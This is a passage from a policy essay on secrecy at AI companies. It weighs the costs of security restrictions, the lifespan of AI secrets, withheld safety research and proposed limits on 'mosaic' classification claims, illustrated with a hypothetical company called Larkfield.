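The most obvious drawback is slower research. If 300 Larkfield engineers each need restricted material twice a month and lose half a day each time, the company loses 300 working days a month, or the work of about 14 full-time engineers.

Other losses are harder to count. In *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), often called the Corson report, a National Academies panel of American scientists and officials examined whether the United States should restrict scientific communication to keep technology from the Soviet Union. The panel warned that restrictions limit informal feedback, delay the discovery of errors and discourage good researchers from entering a field. It also suggested that Soviet weapons designers might get little from the American science their country collected, partly because Soviet military research was so secretive and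 compartmentalised. Larkfield's compartments could likewise keep a useful result from the one engineer who would know how to use it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL1 and ISL2 to impose little burden, and ISL3 to impose noticeable constraints like those defence contractors already accept. ISL4 adds strict rules on international travel, requires staff to report relationships, and subjects them to searches when they leave secure workspaces. ISL5 bans remote work on insights, may require staff to live on site, and allows no exceptions even when systems are down. Protecting weights requires fewer restrictions on daily work than protecting insights does.

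The experts consulted mostly agreed about these costs, and even those who stressed the expense did not generally deny the need for strong security. They disagreed about whether the benefits justified the costs in a particular organisation. On physical measures such as soundproofing, the disagreement partly followed professional background. Most experts from the intelligence world thought these measures essential against nation states, while some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

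Over-restriction also weakens the labels, as Quist warned. If Larkfield labels all 390 items when 166 labels would do, more than half the labels add only insurance against a leak. Staff can't tell which labels those are, and they will probably start ignoring any that get in their way. A few silly examples, like the cartoon that Google marked "Confidential", make staff more likely to do so.

The Pentagon's Militarily Critical Technologies List was meant to show exporters and officials which technologies to control. By 1982 it was about 700 pages long and ranged from specific hardware to generic definitions. Part of it was classified, so some exporters it applied to couldn't read it. The National Academies panel judged it useless for guiding controls on scientific communication and recommended cutting it drastically.

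### Safety research behind closed doors

Secrecy can also slow AI safety research. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, describes what happens when developers keep this research to themselves. Each company needs its own team for every problem, and may release a model that a competitor's unpublished technique would have made safer. Outside researchers have to guess what the companies are doing, so they may duplicate the companies' work, or neglect an obvious problem because they assume a company is already working on it.

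The post's evidence is mostly personal testimony. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had published most of its work relevant to existential risk. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled resistance on several projects to publishing research that drew attention to such risks. The post's author is confident that companies hold some safety research back, but is much less sure why. He thinks lack of time and the small size of many results probably explain most of it.

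None of this testimony directly concerns mosaic claims, but the post cites a closer parallel from the self-driving car industry. In a 2025 interview study by Sandhaus and colleagues, interviewees treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data. Some also worried that sharing data would reveal details of their machine-learning systems. That worry may be reasonable, but a company could also use it to justify withholding records it would prefer to keep private anyway.

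Duplication has some benefits. The post's author suggests that a team that has to work out a safety technique for itself may understand it better and apply it more carefully. But duplicating work is an inefficient way to train a team, and it doesn't help outside researchers.

### The case for openness

The Corson panel looked closely at the known cases in which the United States had lost important military technology. It saw no documented example that resulted directly from open scientific communication. Legal purchases of equipment, espionage and illegal trade had done more damage. The panel therefore recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

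1. It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
2. It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source of information about it, or any other source is a friendly country with controls that are just as secure.

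The panel preferred what it called "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy. Its main example was the transistor, about which American developers freely shared information in the early 1950s. The panel credited this openness with greatly stimulating the electronics and computer industries and giving the United States a large lead.

The four conditions would rule out most mosaic claims, because showing that an asset might help somebody does not meet the third, but they would not necessarily exempt a training recipe. In its chapter on costs and benefits, the National Academies panel singled out research that produces a manufacturing "recipe", because the scientific concepts have little practical use without it. Like Frank at Livermore, the panel thought such know-how was hard to pass on in writing, but copied training scripts are a partial exception.

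A second argument for openness comes from computer security. In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) draw on the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a military cipher system should remain secure even if the enemy obtains a complete description of it. They accept that hiding a well-built system can make an attack somewhat harder. But a company that relies on hiding may neglect its other defences, and hiding a flaw doesn't stop an attacker from finding it. Publishing the flaw lets others fix it and avoid repeating it.

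Hall and colleagues don't recommend publishing everything at once. Researchers who find a flaw normally tell the developer first, wait for a fix, and then publish. Hall and colleagues also cite security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly.

### Methods, flaws and dangerous knowledge

The argument from computer security applies better to flaws than to methods. If Larkfield's model invents court cases when it reads very long documents, keeping quiet about the flaw doesn't protect the lawyers who rely on the model. Withholding the finding about the value of proofs slows other developers down, but it doesn't expose anyone to a hidden defect. Kerckhoffs also allowed the users of a cipher to keep the key secret, and the finding about proofs is more like the key than the cipher because it loses its commercial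 value once everyone has it.

However, outsiders sometimes need to know the method to understand the flaw. In *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 essay on what AI companies' employees know that outsiders don't, Buck and Anders say they would like to learn more about how companies train reasoning models. Researchers check a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour, and training that shapes the model's final answers may also affect that reasoning, so part of the training recipe is also safety information.

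Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, argues that such overlaps are small. Toner leads a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. She lists the information that the public or government most needs, including the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, the goals developers train their models to pursue, developers' reasons for thinking their precautions are adequate, and how far AI is automating developers' own research. She considers architectures, training recipes and full datasets more commercially sensitive.

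Her distinction works well for single items but less well for combinations, since Larkfield's evaluation tables belong to two revealing sets even though they contain only test results. She also suggests a way around this, which is to disclose information without publishing it. A company can give some information to the government, or let an independent auditor examine it on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. Toner adds that the information is already at risk from spies while the company holds it, so disclosure should be judged by the extra risk it would create.

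Another argument for restriction is that some insights could help people do serious harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think techniques for improving a finished model may deserve particular attention. Many are cheap, so a small team could use them to make a freely available model more dangerous without training its own. US officials had a similar concern in the 1990s, according to a former official whose remarks were published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, after the September 2001 attacks. They had recognised that areas such as biotechnology could greatly help states or terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction.

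This is a good reason to accept greater burdens to protect some facts. But a reviewer still has to name the dangerous fact and the items that lead to it. The finding about proofs and contracts doesn't become a weapons risk just because another team at Larkfield works on biology.

### How long does an AI secret last?

Protecting a secret is less useful if it will soon come out anyway. Buck, a safety researcher outside the AI companies, asked how far into the future he would have to see to learn as much as he would by taking a job at one. He estimated 2.5 months, similar to the median answer from company staff he asked.

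That figure is an informed guess and does not directly measure commercial leads. Buck was asking about information that would help make AI go well, and he often talks to people inside the companies, so most outsiders are probably further behind. Buck and Anders also give examples of secrets that lasted longer. OpenAI finished the first stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept the advance behind o1 secret for about ten months. But Anthropic and OpenAI both knew one important result about how to balance model size against training data before Google DeepMind published it, so several companies can hold the same secret while each thinks it is the only one.

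Buck and Anders also point out that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind the best closed ones, which they think suggests that closed developers don't have many valuable secrets. But they acknowledge that developers of open models probably trained them partly on the outputs of closed ones, which would make the gap in methods larger than the gap in performance. One commenter on their essay believed that companies had kept many trade secrets from the public, and that ideas moved between companies much more than from companies to open developers. If so, Larkfield's closest competitor might learn a secret long before a university did.

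The number of people who know a secret also affects how long it lasts. In *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, Quist proposed a rough model in which the risk of a leak rises in proportion to that number. He guessed that one cleared person in 100,000 is a spy, and that one work-related message in 10,000, or one conversation in 1,000, accidentally includes something secret. He thought these figures might be accurate to within a factor of ten.

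Suppose 200 people at Larkfield know about the proofs, and each has 50 conversations a year with outsiders about work. The expected number of slips is

200 × 50 × 0.001 = 10 a year

If one listener in ten works for a rival and understands what was said, the secret would reach a rival about once a year. Restricting advertisements and invoices would not prevent this. If everyone also wrote 50 messages a year to outsiders, only one of all those messages would be expected to contain the secret. A reviewer who caught 99 per cent of such mistakes would reduce that to one in a hundred years, but nobody can review conversations in the same way.

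### When a lead is too short to protect

A simple calculation shows how much a short lead matters:

value of protection = reduction in risk × months of lead remaining × value of each month

Suppose new controls cost $500,000, take two months to set up, and reduce the chance that a rival assembles the secret from 40 per cent to 10 per cent. Suppose also that each month of exclusive use is worth $1 million, and that a leak would end exclusive use as soon as the controls were ready. If Larkfield would otherwise have the secret to itself for ten months, eight months remain after setup and the controls are worth $2.4 million. If it would have only 2.5 months, half a month remains and the controls are worth $150,000, much less than they cost. In that second case, controls that broke up only some of the revealing sets and reduced the risk to 25 per cent would be worth $75,000.

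Controls also shorten the lead. If they slow research by 5 per cent, Larkfield loses about 0.6 months of progress a year, nearly a quarter of a 2.5-month lead. A measure that everyone must follow every day therefore needs a stronger justification than one that affects only the invoices.

These calculations apply to commercial secrets. A technique that helps people build weapons can remain dangerous long after every developer knows it, and delaying its spread by a few months may be valuable. Leads may also get shorter or longer. Buck and Anders expect employees' advantage to shrink in the near term, as competition makes companies release models sooner. But the advantage could grow if one company moved far ahead, perhaps by using its own AI to speed up research, and no longer needed to release its best models quickly.

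### Limits on mosaic claims

Larkfield could set a few conditions for restricting an item because of what it might reveal in combination with others. A difficult case is a table showing how often Larkfield's model invents court cases. The rate jumps when documents exceed 60 pages. A security manager wants to withhold the table because it "could be combined with other information".

The manager would first have to name the protected fact and the items that together reveal it. Here, the fact is the length of the longest documents used in training. With the public tokenizer, a rival could convert 60 pages into about 40,000 tokens and guess that the training documents were no longer than that. Stating the risk this specifically lets an engineer check it. The US classification order already imposes this requirement on officials, though judges have enforced it loosely.

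Next, the manager would have to show that the table is still the missing piece. The public tokenizer helps the manager's case, because it makes the table more revealing. But if Larkfield's website already advises customers to keep documents under 60 pages, withholding the table hides nothing. The appeals court in the *American Friends* case asked a similar question about the Pentagon's research bulletins, and the Corson panel's fourth condition has the same purpose.

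The restriction would also need an expiry date, such as the release of the next model. Government secrets already have a default expiry date, as in the Department of Commerce's *Duration of classification*. A default matters because officials seldom choose an end date when they don't have to. Only 5 per cent of the government's original classification decisions in the 1991 financial year specified a date or event for declassification, according to figures that Quist quotes. The government's usual ten years would be far too long for most training methods. Industry leaders told the Corson panel that controls should end promptly once a technology is no longer state of the art or the United States is no longer the only source. Larkfield could review each restriction after three months and lift it unless someone makes the case for keeping it.

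Someone outside the team should be able to challenge the restriction. The current US executive order encourages people with authorised access to question classifications they think are wrong, and lets them appeal to an interagency panel. A company would have to share the restricted information with the challenger, but this adds little risk. In Quist's model, telling one more person when 200 already know increases the chance of a deliberate leak by a relative 0.5 per cent. A greater risk is that the challenger depends on the security manager for promotion, so a board member or outside auditor might be a better choice.

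Finally, Larkfield could exempt safety information and disclosures to regulators. Customers would then get the table even though the manager's claim is correct, because lawyers need to know the model becomes unreliable after 60 pages. Removing the page number would protect the training detail but make the warning much less useful. If the table instead showed how to make the model help with a crime, Larkfield could tell the regulator first and delay publication until it had a fix, as security researchers do.

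This last limit is only partly in place. Some laws already require safety reports or protect certain whistleblowers, but Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that existing American laws left most AI whistleblowing unprotected because they focused on illegal conduct. She urged Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, the public description doesn't make clear whether the agreement is binding, and doesn't appear to cover safety techniques. The post proposes going further by letting outside auditors read a company's unpublished safety research under a confidentiality agreement.

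No AI developer is publicly known to apply any of the five limits to mosaic claims, so within AI companies they remain proposals. Larkfield could find out with little effort whether it needs them. The Corson panel recommended that the government regularly count the restrictions it placed on research, and Larkfield could count its own and record how many survive a challenge. It should challenge some labels at random, because staff will usually complain only about the ones that get in their way.
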